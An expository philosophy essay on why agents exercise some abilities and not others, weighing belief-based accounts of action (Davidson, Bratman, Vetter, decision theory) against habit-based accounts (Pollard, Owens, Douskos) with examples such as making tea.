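# Habits and Dispositions as Explanations of Which Abilities an Agent Exercises

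## The question and the terms it needs

At any moment an agent can do many more things than it is doing. Philosophers of action and psychologists who study habit disagree about what determines which of those things it does. On one view, agents act on their beliefs, doing what they think they can do and expect to serve their ends. Rival views attribute much of what agents do to habits, tendencies trained by past rewards, or mechanisms of bodily control, and hold that none of these need be a belief.

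Suppose a woman makes tea while telling a friend about her holiday. She fills the kettle, looks for the pot and warms it, hardly pausing in her story. She could also make coffee, whistle, or tell the story in French, but she does none of these. The selection question is why she exercises this ability now and not another that she also has. Her wanting tea is part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why she reaches for the pot when a mug would do, or why, on a morning when she meant to make coffee, she may find herself holding a teabag.

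In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) used head-mounted cameras to record where three people looked as they made a cup of tea. The task took about four minutes and involved 40 to 50 separate acts. Gaze reached the next object about half a second before the hand began to move, and fewer than one look in twenty was at something irrelevant. One man was putting the lid back on a full kettle when someone remarked that he was making tea for only one person, and he turned back and started to remove the lid. Land and colleagues describe the routine as running with little conscious involvement, though they measured gaze, not awareness.

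A more recent experiment is closer to the case of making tea while talking. Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, had 25 adults make tea and a sandwich while counting backwards aloud from 357, by ones during one task and by threes during the other. Everyone finished, but counting by threes slowed them down (tea took 187 seconds on average, against 161). Their eyes also wandered more and looked less far ahead of what their hands were doing. The experiment had no condition without counting, so it can't show how counting by ones affected them. Still, a routine that slows when the arithmetic gets harder isn't a reflex, though it isn't plausibly a series of fifty decisions either.

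In psychology, the question is how habits and goals together guide the selection of actions. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who walks the usual route across campus, meets a barrier, and changes course for a door that is still open. On their reading, familiar surroundings triggered the first route, and a conscious goal took over at the barrier. They note that other researchers think specific goals drive all human action, which would include the first route.

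### Ability, disposition and habit

An ability is an agent's power to perform some kind of action, and the agent keeps it even when not using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) counts speaking French as an ability but not understanding French, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. It also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when nothing prevents her from serving. The selection question is mostly about specific abilities, since the lack of a court and racquet is enough to explain why she isn't serving.

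A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass is disposed to break when struck, and some people are disposed to lose their tempers when provoked. Like abilities, dispositions persist while nothing is happening, which is one reason many philosophers have tried to define abilities as a special kind of disposition. But a person can have an ability without being disposed to exercise it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet and have no tendency to do it. There are also dispositions that nobody calls abilities, such as many people's disposition to miss their first deadlines. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, adds the disposition to take on more departmental duties than fairness demands.

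According to Mayr and Vetter (2023) in *Adaptive abilities*, the bad dispositions lack control. A person can run or refrain from running, but blushing happens to her. They stress that control covers how she acts as well as whether she acts. For example, a lecturer who sees that time is running short trims her talk as she goes.

The ability to do the alphabet samba does not explain why anybody would do it on a given evening. A disposition explains a little more, because specifying a disposition means specifying the circumstances in which it shows. A disposition is therefore at least a candidate answer to the selection question, while abilities are the options from which the selection is made.

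The disposition that comes up most often is habit, a disposition to act in a certain way in familiar circumstances, acquired by acting that way repeatedly. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, start from much the same definition. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, describes the usual psychological mechanism, in which repetition in a constant setting builds an association between a cue and a response, and the cue then prompts the response automatically. Many philosophers would also include automaticity in the definition. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, counts behaviour as habitual when it is repeated, involves no deliberation or trying, and remains under the agent's control. But Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, argues that a person can deliberate about whether to do something and still do it out of habit, so it is safer to leave automaticity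 out of the definition and treat it as a further claim that may or may not be true. Habits also don't have to be rigid. Bermúdez and Felletti observe that a practised drinker's reach for a coffee cup varies slightly each time because it adapts to where the cup is.

Hornett also says that if Alice habitually sings in the shower, for example, an explanation by habit has to make clear why the habit leads her to sing and not to beatbox, and why in the shower and not at the office. This is the selection question again, applied to explanations by habit.

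Habit might start an action, or it might only smooth the performance of an action that something else started. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in Britain and Australia, six times a day for a week, what they were doing and how far it was habitual in each of these respects. By these reports, habit started 65% of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88%, while 76% were in line with what the person intended. Since 65 and 76 add up to 141, at least 41% of the behaviours must have been both started by habit and in line with intention. Habit and intention therefore often agree, and when they do we can learn little about which of them selected the behaviour. The figures also depend on people's own judgement of what started their behaviour, which is close to the question in dispute.

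*There Are No Habitual Actions*, from the lecture notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, reserves "habitual" for the processes behind an action, because even a textbook case of habitual action probably involves several processes, only some of which are habits.

### Ability and trying

A natural way to say what an ability is goes back to G. E. Moore, the early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher. It is the simple conditional analysis:

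An agent has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried to do A.

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis of ability comes from a case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. The conditional is true of him, since he would have taken one if he had chosen to. Yet his aversion leaves him unable to touch them, so an obstacle to trying can take away an ability just as a broken arm can.

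If a person's conviction that she can't do something stops her from ever trying, has she lost the ability, or does she have it and never use it? Vetter and Jaster discuss a reply by Kadri Vihvelin, who defends a dispositional account of ability. Vihvelin would allow either description, depending on the context, so one can say that the person is able to do it but unable to try. Vetter and Jaster think that, in at least one important sense, having an ability requires being able to initiate the action, and that working machinery alone is not enough.

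Vetter thinks that not every use of an ability begins with trying. If every use did, the selection question would reduce to the question of why agents try what they try. She reports scratching her nose while thinking about a sentence, without having tried or decided to, though the scratch took a coordinated movement of arm and fingers. A cyclist who nearly loses her balance on a wet road makes a series of skilled corrections with no time to choose any of them. Some philosophers hold that every action involves trying, or even that the action and the trying are identical. But a trying that is identical to the action can't explain why the action occurred, so this reply would not reduce the selection question to one about trying.

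### Beliefs about ability, means and outcome

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. People's beliefs normally show in what they say, infer and do, though it is disputed which of these is essential to believing. The woman in the kitchen plausibly has at least three beliefs that bear on her tea. She believes that she is able to make it, which is an ability belief. She believes that pouring boiling water over the leaves is a way to make it, which is a means belief, a belief that a certain way of acting will achieve what one intends. She also believes that making tea will cheer up her friend, which we can call an outcome belief.

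People often have one of these without the others. A hotel guest may be sure that she can get the shower to run hot without knowing which way to turn the tap. A retired ski instructor may believe, correctly, that skiers turn by shifting their weight, but also believe that her knees will never let her do it again. Someone may be confident that she can make tea and know exactly how, but think that her friend hates it. Whether a belief is about means or outcome depends on how the action is described. If a woman intends to cheer up her friend, her belief that tea will do it is a means belief. But redescribing the action doesn't turn a means or outcome belief into an ability belief.

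The distinction matters for the standard philosophical explanation of action, which comes from Donald Davidson. On that account, a man eats a red sweet because he wants one and believes that what he is doing is a way of eating one. The explanation includes a desire and a means belief, but no belief that he can do it. Anyone who holds that agents select among the abilities they believe they have is adding to Davidson's account, and needs a separate argument for the addition.

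Philosophers discuss ability beliefs when they ask whether a person can use an ability she doesn't believe she has, as some neurological patients seem to. Vetter remarks that knowledge of our abilities is crucial to deliberation. For example, riding a bicycle to the office is not a serious option for someone who can't ride. This is surely right about people who are working out what to do, but it leaves open what happens when someone isn't deliberating.

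The dispute over skill is about means beliefs, which are beliefs about how to achieve an intention. Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of acting, that it is a way to do it. A related principle, doxastic guidance, holds that means beliefs guide everyone who acts with an intention. Critics of both ask whether any belief guides the fine detail of a practised movement.

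Disputes about training by reward are about whether outcome beliefs explain the agent's behavior. An agent that repeats a rewarded action may expect another reward, or the earlier rewards may simply have strengthened its tendency to act that way. In a slip, a habit can conflict with a means belief, as when someone drives to the old office despite knowing that the firm has moved. The first use of an ability is hard for a habit theorist to explain, because a person who has never done something has no habit of doing it, whatever she believes about her chances of success.

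### States of the person and processes inside the person

Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content that one can put in a sentence, such as "the kettle is full". A person can have such an attitude without thinking about it. The woman believed that her kettle was in the kitchen even while she was asleep. This was a stored belief, which becomes conscious when she calls it to mind. Pointing out that nobody at breakfast thinks "I am able to lift a kettle" is therefore a poor objection to the belief view, because its defenders can say that a stored belief helped produce the movement. The better objection is that no mental state with that content, stored or conscious, helped produce the movement, but this is much harder to establish.

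One can describe the same episode at several levels, which is part of the difficulty. In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) distinguishes four, building on the vision scientist David Marr and the computer scientist Allen Newell. The agentive level describes a person who has goals and beliefs and takes means to her ends. The functional, computational and neural levels below it describe a visual system or a patch of cortex. Pavese places abilities at the agentive level, so the ability to make tea belongs to a person and not to her visual cortex.

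A non-attitudinal mechanism is a process that helps to produce action but is not a belief, desire or intention. Motor representations are a leading candidate. Bermúdez and Felletti describe them as fine-grained and non-propositional, closer to a specification of grip and reach than to a statement. Finding such a process does not show that belief played no part, because the process may be how a belief or an intention takes effect. It competes with the belief view only if it selects the action when no belief favours it.

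### Use and success

Explaining which ability an agent uses is also different from explaining why its use succeeds. Mayr and Vetter imagine two archers. Anna, an expert, does everything right. She exercises her ability to hit the target but misses because a gust of wind carries her arrow off at the last moment. Bela, a novice with no idea what he is doing, lacks that ability but hits the target by luck.

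A case of Pavese's shows that what explains why an agent acts can differ from what explains why she succeeds, even when she succeeds every time. Susie believes that she can annoy John by smoking. What really annoys him is her having something on her lips, so she annoys him whenever she tries. Her belief explains why she lights the cigarette, but it does not explain why he is annoyed, or at least not correctly. Similarly, even if only knowledge of how to swim could explain why a swimmer so reliably stays afloat, it would not follow that this knowledge explains why she went swimming this morning instead of running. Arguments from the reliability of skilled performance therefore need a further step before they bear on which abilities an agent exercises.

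### The rival answers

According to the belief view, an agent exercises the abilities that it believes it has and expects to serve its ends. Defenders of this view argue that without such beliefs, acting would be guesswork. The habit view holds that familiar circumstances can lead an agent to do what it has repeatedly done before, even if it has no belief that favors doing so. Reward theorists hold that past rewards strengthen some dispositions more than others, and that the agent acts on the strongest one whether or not it expects a reward this time. A fourth group accepts that intentions determine what the agent sets out to do, but attributes the remaining details to motor representations and other mechanisms that are not attitudes, rather than to beliefs. Some philosophers reply to all three rivals of the belief view that a disposition that reliably guides action in this way is already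 a belief, whatever the agent would say if asked.

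## The view that agents act on beliefs about what they can do

### Desire, belief and cause

The belief view builds on Davidson's 1963 account, which explains an action by a desire and a belief about the means to satisfy it. Davidson called this pair a primary reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it as a favourable attitude towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. According to *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter 2015), Davidson required two beliefs, a general one about the kind of act and a singular one about the act itself. The woman in the kitchen must believe that pouring boiling water over leaves makes tea, and also that she is now doing this.

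The pair rationalises the action by showing what the agent saw in it. Davidson also claimed, more controversially, that the pair causes the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people often have several reasons for doing what they do and act on only one of them. The woman may want both to cheer up her friend and to have an excuse to leave the room. Either desire would make sense of her going to put the kettle on, so if only one of them was her reason, something else must distinguish it, and Davidson thought that only causation could.

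The causal claim makes the model relevant to the selection question. At any moment a person has many desires and many beliefs about how to satisfy them, and most of these desire-belief pairs lead to no action. She fills the kettle because one pair caused her to. But the model includes no account of why that pair caused an action and the others did not, so a defender of the belief view has to supply one.

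The model explains attempts best. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, thinks it is incomplete but gives a clear example of what it does explain. Someone goes to the fridge because she wants water and believes there is some inside. Her desire and belief explain why she goes equally well if the fridge is empty. The selection question is mostly about what an agent sets out to do, so the fact that beliefs can be false is no objection here.

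Most philosophers of action still accept some version of this view, usually with an intention coming between the desire and the movement. One recent dissent, *The Priority of Intentional Action*, argues that people can recognise an intention only if they can already recognise an intentional action, so the usual order of explanation is backwards. But this is mainly a claim about concepts, and even if it is right, an intention could still cause someone to act.

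### Intentions as plans

Davidson first tried to do without intention as a separate state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave this up because people intend things they have not begun to do, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open. Michael Bratman, whose 1987 book shaped much of the later discussion, treats intentions as partial plans. They control an agent's conduct, and she reasons from them to further steps and does not readily reconsider them. Bratman holds that a rational agent's intentions are consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and that she intends whatever she believes necessary to carry them out. If the woman intends on Monday to give her friend tea on Friday, and believes that she has run out, she will intend to buy some. She will turn down an invitation that would keep her out all Friday afternoon.

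Plans help the belief view explain actions that people perform without deliberating at the time. Suppose someone relies on her beliefs on Monday to decide between tea and coffee for Friday. On Friday she doesn't need to compare them again. She still has to make smaller decisions, such as which pot to use, and a belief about which one is clean may be enough to decide that.

### The choice rule

Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, offers an account of why one desire and belief prevail over the rest. In the version that suits the belief view, an agent chooses, among the acts she believes available, the one with the highest expected value:

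EV(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

Here A is an act and O stands for each of its possible outcomes in turn. P(O | A) is the probability the agent assigns to O if she does A, and V(O) is how much she values O. Suppose the woman thinks tea has an 80% chance of cheering up her friend and coffee a 50% chance, and that she values a cheerful friend at 10 and an unchanged one at 0. Tea then scores 8 and coffee 5, so she makes tea.

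Her beliefs about means and outcomes enter this calculation through P, but her beliefs about what she can do enter earlier, by determining which acts receive a score. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that someone who knew all of an agent's probabilities and values still couldn't predict what she would do without knowing her options. He imagines a person who can turn left or right. If the list of options also included lifting off into the sky, that act might get the highest score, and the rule would then prescribe something she can't do.

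Schwarz requires that an option be something the agent can actually bring about by a decision, whatever she believes about it. The belief view replaces ability with belief, and one of his cases shows why. An agent believes that her options are A and B, when in fact they are A and C, and both B and C are better than A. It would be wrong to expect her to do C, since she has no idea that she can. Schwarz thinks it equally wrong to expect her to do B, since she can't. A defender of the belief view can reply that she will attempt B, and that the attempt is what needs explaining.

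Doubt about one's abilities causes more trouble for this view than false belief does. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz describes Bob, who suspects but does not believe outright that the button in front of him is a light switch. He is right, so he is able to turn on the light by pressing it. Suppose he gives this a probability of 0.6, fears that the button otherwise sets off an alarm, and values light at 10 and a false alarm at −20. If his option is "turn on the light by pressing the button", light is certain given the act, and the option scores 10. If his option is just "press the button", it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and he does better not to press it. Given what Bob believes, he plainly ought to think of the act as pressing the button. But then his doubt about whether he can turn on the light affects the probabilities he gives to outcomes, not which options he has.

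If every doubt about ability can be moved in this way, the options become little more than attempts or decisions, and the agent may not need any belief of the form "I am able to do A". Schwarz considers treating options as inner acts of trying or deciding, but is not fully satisfied with this. He prefers formal placeholders, one for each decision the agent can make, which do not describe any act. On either proposal, nearly all the beliefs that guide the choice are about what would follow from a decision. The choice rule therefore fits the claim that agents select by belief better than the claim that they select by beliefs about ability in particular.

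Agents do not have to do arithmetic for this to be true of them, and they may not even have degrees of belief. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, suggests that they instead have beliefs about how likely things are, and that these beliefs rest on approximate representations of magnitude, which researchers have found in almost every animal they have studied.

### The guesswork argument

A more direct argument for ability beliefs comes from Vetter, in *An Agency-Based Epistemology of Modality*. It concerns a person with a mug of tea in front of her, and it runs as follows:

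1. She wants some tea and knows that the mug contains tea.
2. This doesn't settle what she should do. She might extend her hand and grasp the mug, but she might also try to extend her lips to it, move it by telepathy, or touch it and pull it along by adhesion.
3. If she had no knowledge of what she could do, she would have to try these things until one of them worked, and even her simplest actions would be "chaotic guesswork".
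4. People do not behave like this. They reach for the mug.
5. So they already know something about their own abilities, and about what the things around them allow them to do.

The telepathy example shows why means beliefs alone are not enough. Moving the mug by telepathy would be an excellent means of getting the tea, and the drinker may well believe that anyone who could do it would be drinking by now, but she can't do it. A follower of Davidson might build this into the means belief by saying she must believe that grasping the mug is a way *for her* to get the tea. But this accepts Vetter's point, since that belief is partly about her abilities.

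Vetter doesn't assume that people rehearse such knowledge or that they worked it out. She allows that some of it may be innate, and finds it unsurprising that evolution would equip us to see at once that we can fit into a cave and the tiger behind us can't. She also allows an exception for infants, who may well begin with something like guesswork and acquire their knowledge by exploring.

However, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Vetter draws. Vetter imagines the drinker without knowledge "or otherwise true representations" of what she can do. So the argument rules out only an agent who lacks both, and a true representation need not be a belief. Part of the drinker's brain may register that the mug is within reach of her right hand. This is a true representation of something she can do, but she may be unable to report it or draw any conclusion from it. If such representations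 are enough to prevent guesswork, the argument is compatible with the rival view that mechanisms other than beliefs select the movement.

The concession is minor for planned action. Someone deciding between the bicycle and the bus reasons from the fact that she can ride, and a state she reasons from is hard to distinguish from a belief. The same is true of inabilities. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability and epistemology*, gives the example of not being able to run a four-minute mile, and remarks that we reason from such facts all the time. But the concession is serious for actions that require no reasoning, such as reaching for a mug.

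The argument also depends less on truth than Vetter's wording suggests. Someone convinced that the mug will come to her if she stares at it would not be guessing at what to do. She would stare steadily, even though the mug never came. An agent's behaviour is orderly because she represents some acts as available and not others, while the truth of those representations explains why she gets her tea. As an answer to the selection question, the argument therefore supports belief, or something like belief, more directly than knowledge.

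### What one must believe in order to intend

Some philosophers approach the topic of beliefs about ability through intention. Davidson held that a person cannot intend what she believes to be impossible. This condition is weak, because someone with no opinion about whether she can open a jar of jam satisfies it. A stronger condition is that a person can intend only what she believes she can do. Bratman's account of plans suggests a reason to accept it. A woman who intends to serve jam at four will count on having the jar open by then, and she can hardly count on that if she has no view about whether she can open it.

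Others hold that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Grice's observation that it is peculiar to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". The peculiarity would be easy to explain if intending involved believing that one will. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further and identify an intention with the belief, formed by practical reasoning, that one will do the thing. By contrast, Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older idea that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief.

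People often try things they doubt they can do. Under the more demanding conditions on intention, a woman who doubts that she can open a jar intends only to try to open it. Bratman says something similar about a person who attempts two things while knowing that she can't do both. But suppose the lid comes off because the woman's grip is stronger than she thought. She has exercised an ability she did not believe she had. This does not violate the conditions on intention, because she never intended to open the jar. So even a correct condition on intention is not enough to establish that agents exercise only the abilities they believe they have. A defender of the belief view would also have to show that agents exercise their abilities only by carrying out intentions to do so, and the jar is at least an apparent counterexample.

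### Whether intentional action requires knowledge

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) started much of this debate, made the stronger claim that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it without having to observe herself. Pavese defends the related view that every intentional action is guided by knowledge, including knowledge that one's means will serve one's end.

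One of Pavese's examples, which other philosophers had used before her, is Mary the Bomber. Mary plants a bomb in her uncle's house and presses a button on her remote, believing correctly that this will set off the bomb. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to be on the frequency that detonates the bomb. Mary tried to kill her uncle and succeeded, but Pavese judges that she did not kill him intentionally. Pavese thinks this is because Mary's belief was true only by luck, so she did not know her plan would work.

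Ordinary people make similar judgements. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports a study in which 478 Americans each read one of several short stories. In one story, Alvin wants to email his congratulations to whoever has won a promotion. He thinks that Ed won it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact Susan won it and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the control version, both of his beliefs are true. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the story from −50 to 50. Across the stories, agreement that the agent had acted intentionally averaged 43 when he was right all along and −10 when his errors cancelled out. Agreement that he knew how to do what he did fell from 40 to 4. Pavese and colleagues take this as support for the knowledge requirement, although about three quarters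 of the effect on judgements of intentional action remained after they controlled for participants' judgements about knowledge.

Even if the requirement is correct, it explains little about selection, for the same reason as in the case of Susie's smoking. Alvin's belief about the address explains why he writes to it, whether or not he has knowledge. Pavese denies that an intentional action can be divided into an attempt and some cooperation from the world, so she would say that an explanation of Alvin's attempt is incomplete. She may be right, but the explanation omits why he succeeded, not why he wrote to that address.

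### The carbon copier

Davidson gave a well-known counterexample to requirements of this kind. A man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know that the tenth is coming through, and he has no confidence that it is. If it is coming through, Davidson says, then he is "certainly doing it intentionally". If Davidson is right, a person can do something intentionally without knowing, or even believing, that he is doing it.

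The example is consistent with Davidson's own condition, because a person can doubt that he will succeed without believing success impossible. It also does not clearly refute the requirement that one believe one *can* do what one intends. The man may be sure that he can make ten copies at once, having often done it, and still doubt that he is doing it today. If he doubts his ability as well, it is less obvious that he intends to make ten copies and not merely to try.

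Michael Thompson and Will Small, who defend Anscombe, ask what the man will do if the tenth copy turns out blank, as *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley, 2022) explains. If he will check the stack and write again until he has all ten, he is in the course of making ten copies whatever happens at the first pressing. He can know this, just as someone can know that she is driving to a friend's house even while she takes a wrong turn. If he has only one attempt, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies, and Thompson and Small deny that he makes them intentionally even if they all come out. They regard his success as luck, like winning a lottery.

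Kirley replies that they have confused a surprising success with a fluke. Suppose a player names a number and wins unless a die lands on it. She wins five times in six, so winning doesn't surprise her, but it is still luck. A dancer who has performed a difficult move in practice, by contrast, may be so nervous at the recital that she badly overestimates the risk of a mistake. If she gets it right, she still does it intentionally, because she is using know-how that she could use again. Kirley thinks that the copier with one attempt is like the dancer, and that people can know how to do something without knowing that they know how. The dancer is not much of a problem for the belief view, since she presumably still believes that she can do the move. Someone who danced even though her nerves had destroyed that belief would be a serious problem for the view.

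Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, prefer an example in which the agent is unquestionably in control. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36% of his official at-bats, while the average player in his league batted .263. Suppose he believes, as he swings, that he is getting a hit, and with superb control he gets one. Shepherd and Carter judge that he gets the hit intentionally but does not know that he is getting it, because he could so easily have failed. They think the same is true of a wowho often spills the yolk but this time cracks an egg cleanly, as she intended. This seems to me a better objection to the knowledge requirement than the copier example, but it does not count against the belief view, because the batter believes he is getting a hit.

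Pavese answers the copier example by requiring only that the agent know success is sufficiently likely. The man knows this about making ten copies, even though he does not know that he will make them. This suits the choice rule, which uses probabilities and can make pressing hard the best option even at modest odds. But it also weakens the requirement. Kieran Setiya describes a person who believes that her hand is paralysed but still tries to clench it. Pavese replies that the person knows she *might* succeed, but knowing that is not much more than not believing it impossible, which was all that Davidson required.

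Other defenders keep the requirement as Anscombe stated it. *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?* argues that it is worth keeping despite the example. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, interprets the claim that we act from practical knowledge as being about the nature of a capacity. On this reading, the supposed counterexamples are possible but odd or untypical exercises of the capacity. Cracking an egg doesn't look odd, though Fix could reply that a case can be common without being a paradigm. Either way, a claim about paradigm cases no longer covers every action. In the remaining cases, a belief that falls short of knowledge may guide the agent, or something other than a belief may. Santiago Amaya uses slips to argue that even doxastic guidance, which requires only belief, fails.

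### What else could prevent guesswork

The belief view is most convincing when an agent receives new information. If the tea drinker hears that someone has glued her mug to the table, she will probably look for a straw. She has had no practice with glued mugs, but she can combine what she has just heard with what she already believes about straws and herself. A disposition to reach for mugs would not by itself produce this behaviour.

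In Vetter's argument, however, the mug isn't glued down and nobody has told the drinker anything. Critics can agree that she doesn't guess, and that something must therefore narrow down the possibilities before she moves, but a trained disposition could do this just as well as a belief could. She has picked up mugs thousands of times, and when she is thirsty, seeing one within reach may be enough to make her reach for it. On this account, telepathy never comes up as an option because it has never worked, so she doesn't need a belief that it is beyond her to rule it out.

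Infants' exploration fits both the belief account and the habit account. Vetter thinks it serves to give infants knowledge of what they can do, but it could also strengthen the movements that succeed and weaken those that fail. Either way, by the end of it infants would no longer be guessing which movements work. Vetter (2024), in *Abilities and the Epistemology of Ordinary Modality*, traces ability knowledge to the experience of one's own agency, especially repeated success, while *Knowing what you can do* (2026) traces its beginnings to exploration and imitation. Most of the episodes that would teach an agent what she can do would therefore also train her to do it.

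In *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, Lam (2023) discusses a different argument from agency to knowledge and distinguishes proving that something is so from explaining it. If Joel would certainly have contacted his friend Ellie had he been alive, his silence may prove that he is dead, but it doesn't explain his death. Similarly, the drinker's orderly behaviour might prove that she knows what she can do, even if that knowledge doesn't explain why her behaviour is orderly. Her knowledge and her orderly behaviour could both result from the same thousands of successful reaches.

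## The view that habits explain action in their own right

The woman in the kitchen warms a pot, though a mug and a teabag would make much the same drink. If her friend asks why, she may answer that she always does. Pollard thinks such answers can be perfectly good explanations, and that philosophers of action have overlooked them because they have been preoccupied with Davidson's question of whether reasons are causes.

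### Pollard's habit explanations

Pollard's *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) starts from everyday remarks, such as that someone puts the kettle on in the morning through force of habit, that a driver carried straight on out of habit and missed her turning, or that biting one's nails is a bad habit. Each remark places the behaviour in a pattern that repetition has made automatic. People usually offer such explanations only to comment on an oddity or account for a mistake, but Pollard thinks they are available for a vast number of actions, including most of what we do to get up, get dressed and leave the house.

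Automatic behaviour of this kind still differs from a reflex. A patient can't keep her leg still when a doctor strikes her knee in the right place, but she can decide not to exercise a habit, for a good reason or on a whim. Pollard calls this intervention control. Because agents have this control, habit doesn't excuse what they do, and a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais is to blame for it. Felletti, in a doctoral dissertation on habitual action, also holds that agents can control what they do from habit, and distinguishes habits from tendencies that come with strong desires or urges.

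A belief and a desire explain why the woman makes tea, but they do less to explain why she uses the pot, since she believes that she could also make it in the mug. Davidson's model doesn't explain why only one of these beliefs led to action, whereas a habit of using the pot would. The habit also helps to explain when she acts, because habits show themselves in particular circumstances. Habits can also explain behaviour that no belief and desire make sense of. On his way out, Pollard reaches for the hook where he usually keeps his keys, even when they aren't there. A mistaken belief that they are there could explain this, but not if he moved them himself a minute ago and knows where he put them.

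Pollard goes further and argues that people who act from habit often do not act for reasons, though they may act rationally. He thinks philosophers who deny this mistakenly treat deliberate action as the model for all rational action. Douskos (2017) also takes habit seriously but disagrees with Pollard in *Habit and Intention*. In his example, someone gets dressed on a workday morning because he is going to work, and also from habit. Douskos thinks both explanations are true and the first is usually more informative. If so, habit is the only explanation available when the agent has no reason for what he does, or no reason for doing it in this particular way.

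### Acting without seeing any good in it

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a condition on intentional action that fits the belief view. According to Raz, people act intentionally when their beliefs about an action lead them to do it and guide them as they do it, which means they see some value in it. They needn't think it the best thing to do. Suppose a man craves sawdust and eats it, although he expects neither enjoyment nor relief from the craving. Raz would doubt that he is eating it intentionally.

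In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) argues against Raz's condition with two examples. Chris walks to a beach, wearing his swimming trunks as he always does, and finds that most people there are naked. He has never undressed in public, and now he has to decide whether to. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. Sarah is at a party and lets slip to an author that she has just read his book. He asks about a chapter she particularly disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him she had some reservations about it.

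Neither Chris nor Sarah weighs the merits of the act or sees anything good in it. We can suppose that Chris is proud of his body and expects no embarrassment. Sarah's honesty will hurt the author without improving his work, and it may damage her career. Yet both know what they are doing and choose to do it. Owens concludes that they act intentionally and that Raz's condition is false. Unlike Pollard, he doesn't think that habitual action has to be automatic. When people worry that a university department is getting into the habit of appointing its own graduates, they fear that it will stop considering anyone else, not that it will appoint them absent-mindedly.

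Perhaps nobody is quite like Chris. Most people who kept their trunks on would do so partly to avoid embarrassment, and Owens grants that habit rarely operates alone. He argues that we can be much surer that Chris acts intentionally than that Chris sees some good in what he does, though he doesn't claim to have excluded every reason an ingenious opponent could find. This is persuasive about Chris, but less so about Sarah, who might say that her answer was good because it was truthful. Owens would reply that she values truthfulness as a trait, and that one can value a trait without seeing any good in a particular act that displays it.

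Owens also needs to explain why Chris differs from the man who eats sawdust. He answers that Chris acquired his habit by choosing, on many occasions, to wear trunks, at first because his parents told him to. He adds that Chris wouldn't let the habit settle the matter if he thought the habit worthless. So Chris's views about value still control what he does, but they are views about the habit, not the act.

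Chris and Sarah may not just be following policies, which Bratman treats as intentions that cover many occasions. Owens thinks that policies and habits differ when the original reasons lapse. Suppose a man runs every morning because he thinks it will add five years to his life, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure. If he keeps running only because that is his policy, his running no longer makes sense. A habit need not depend on any one reason. Someone might walk on Monday because the sun is shining and on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and by Friday he has a habit of walking. Owens thinks it can make sense for him to walk out of habit even on a day when none of his earlier reasons applies. But he also holds that this makes sense because the agent can regard the habit as valuable for its own sake. Although people may regard truthfulness in this way, few think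 of a daily walk like that.

Even if the examples succeed, they count against only part of the belief view. Sarah does not expect her honesty to serve any end, so no outcome belief explains it. But she believes that what she is about to say is true, and nothing in the story suggests she doubts that she can say it. Davidson's model can arguably accommodate her motive too, since she favours telling the truth and believes she is doing so. Owens counts Davidson among his opponents, but the examples count more strongly against Raz's view.

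### Hidden intentions

Defenders of the belief view can also try to account for habits by supposing that they work through intentions the agent doesn't notice. Before arguing against this, Douskos separates habit from skill, because he thinks both sides have confused them. A habit explains why someone did something, while a skill explains how she managed to do it. Being good at the lyre is not in itself a reason to play it now. When a man ties his shoelaces as part of his morning routine, habit helps to explain why he ties them, and skill explains how he makes the right finger movements. Habits can also determine the means someone uses, since putting sugar in one's tea is as much a habit as having tea with breakfast.

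Randolph Clarke, who defends the causal theory of action, discusses a man called Sam who shaves every workday. Sam has a policy of shaving because he wants to look clean-shaven and believes that he has to shave to do so. When he finishes breakfast, he acquires an intention to shave now without deliberating about it, and Clarke allows that agents may be unaware of such intentions. Another philosopher, Fridland, thinks that she brushes her teeth because of an intention that she forms automatically as she approaches the sink. In support, she points out that she doesn't brush them by accident.

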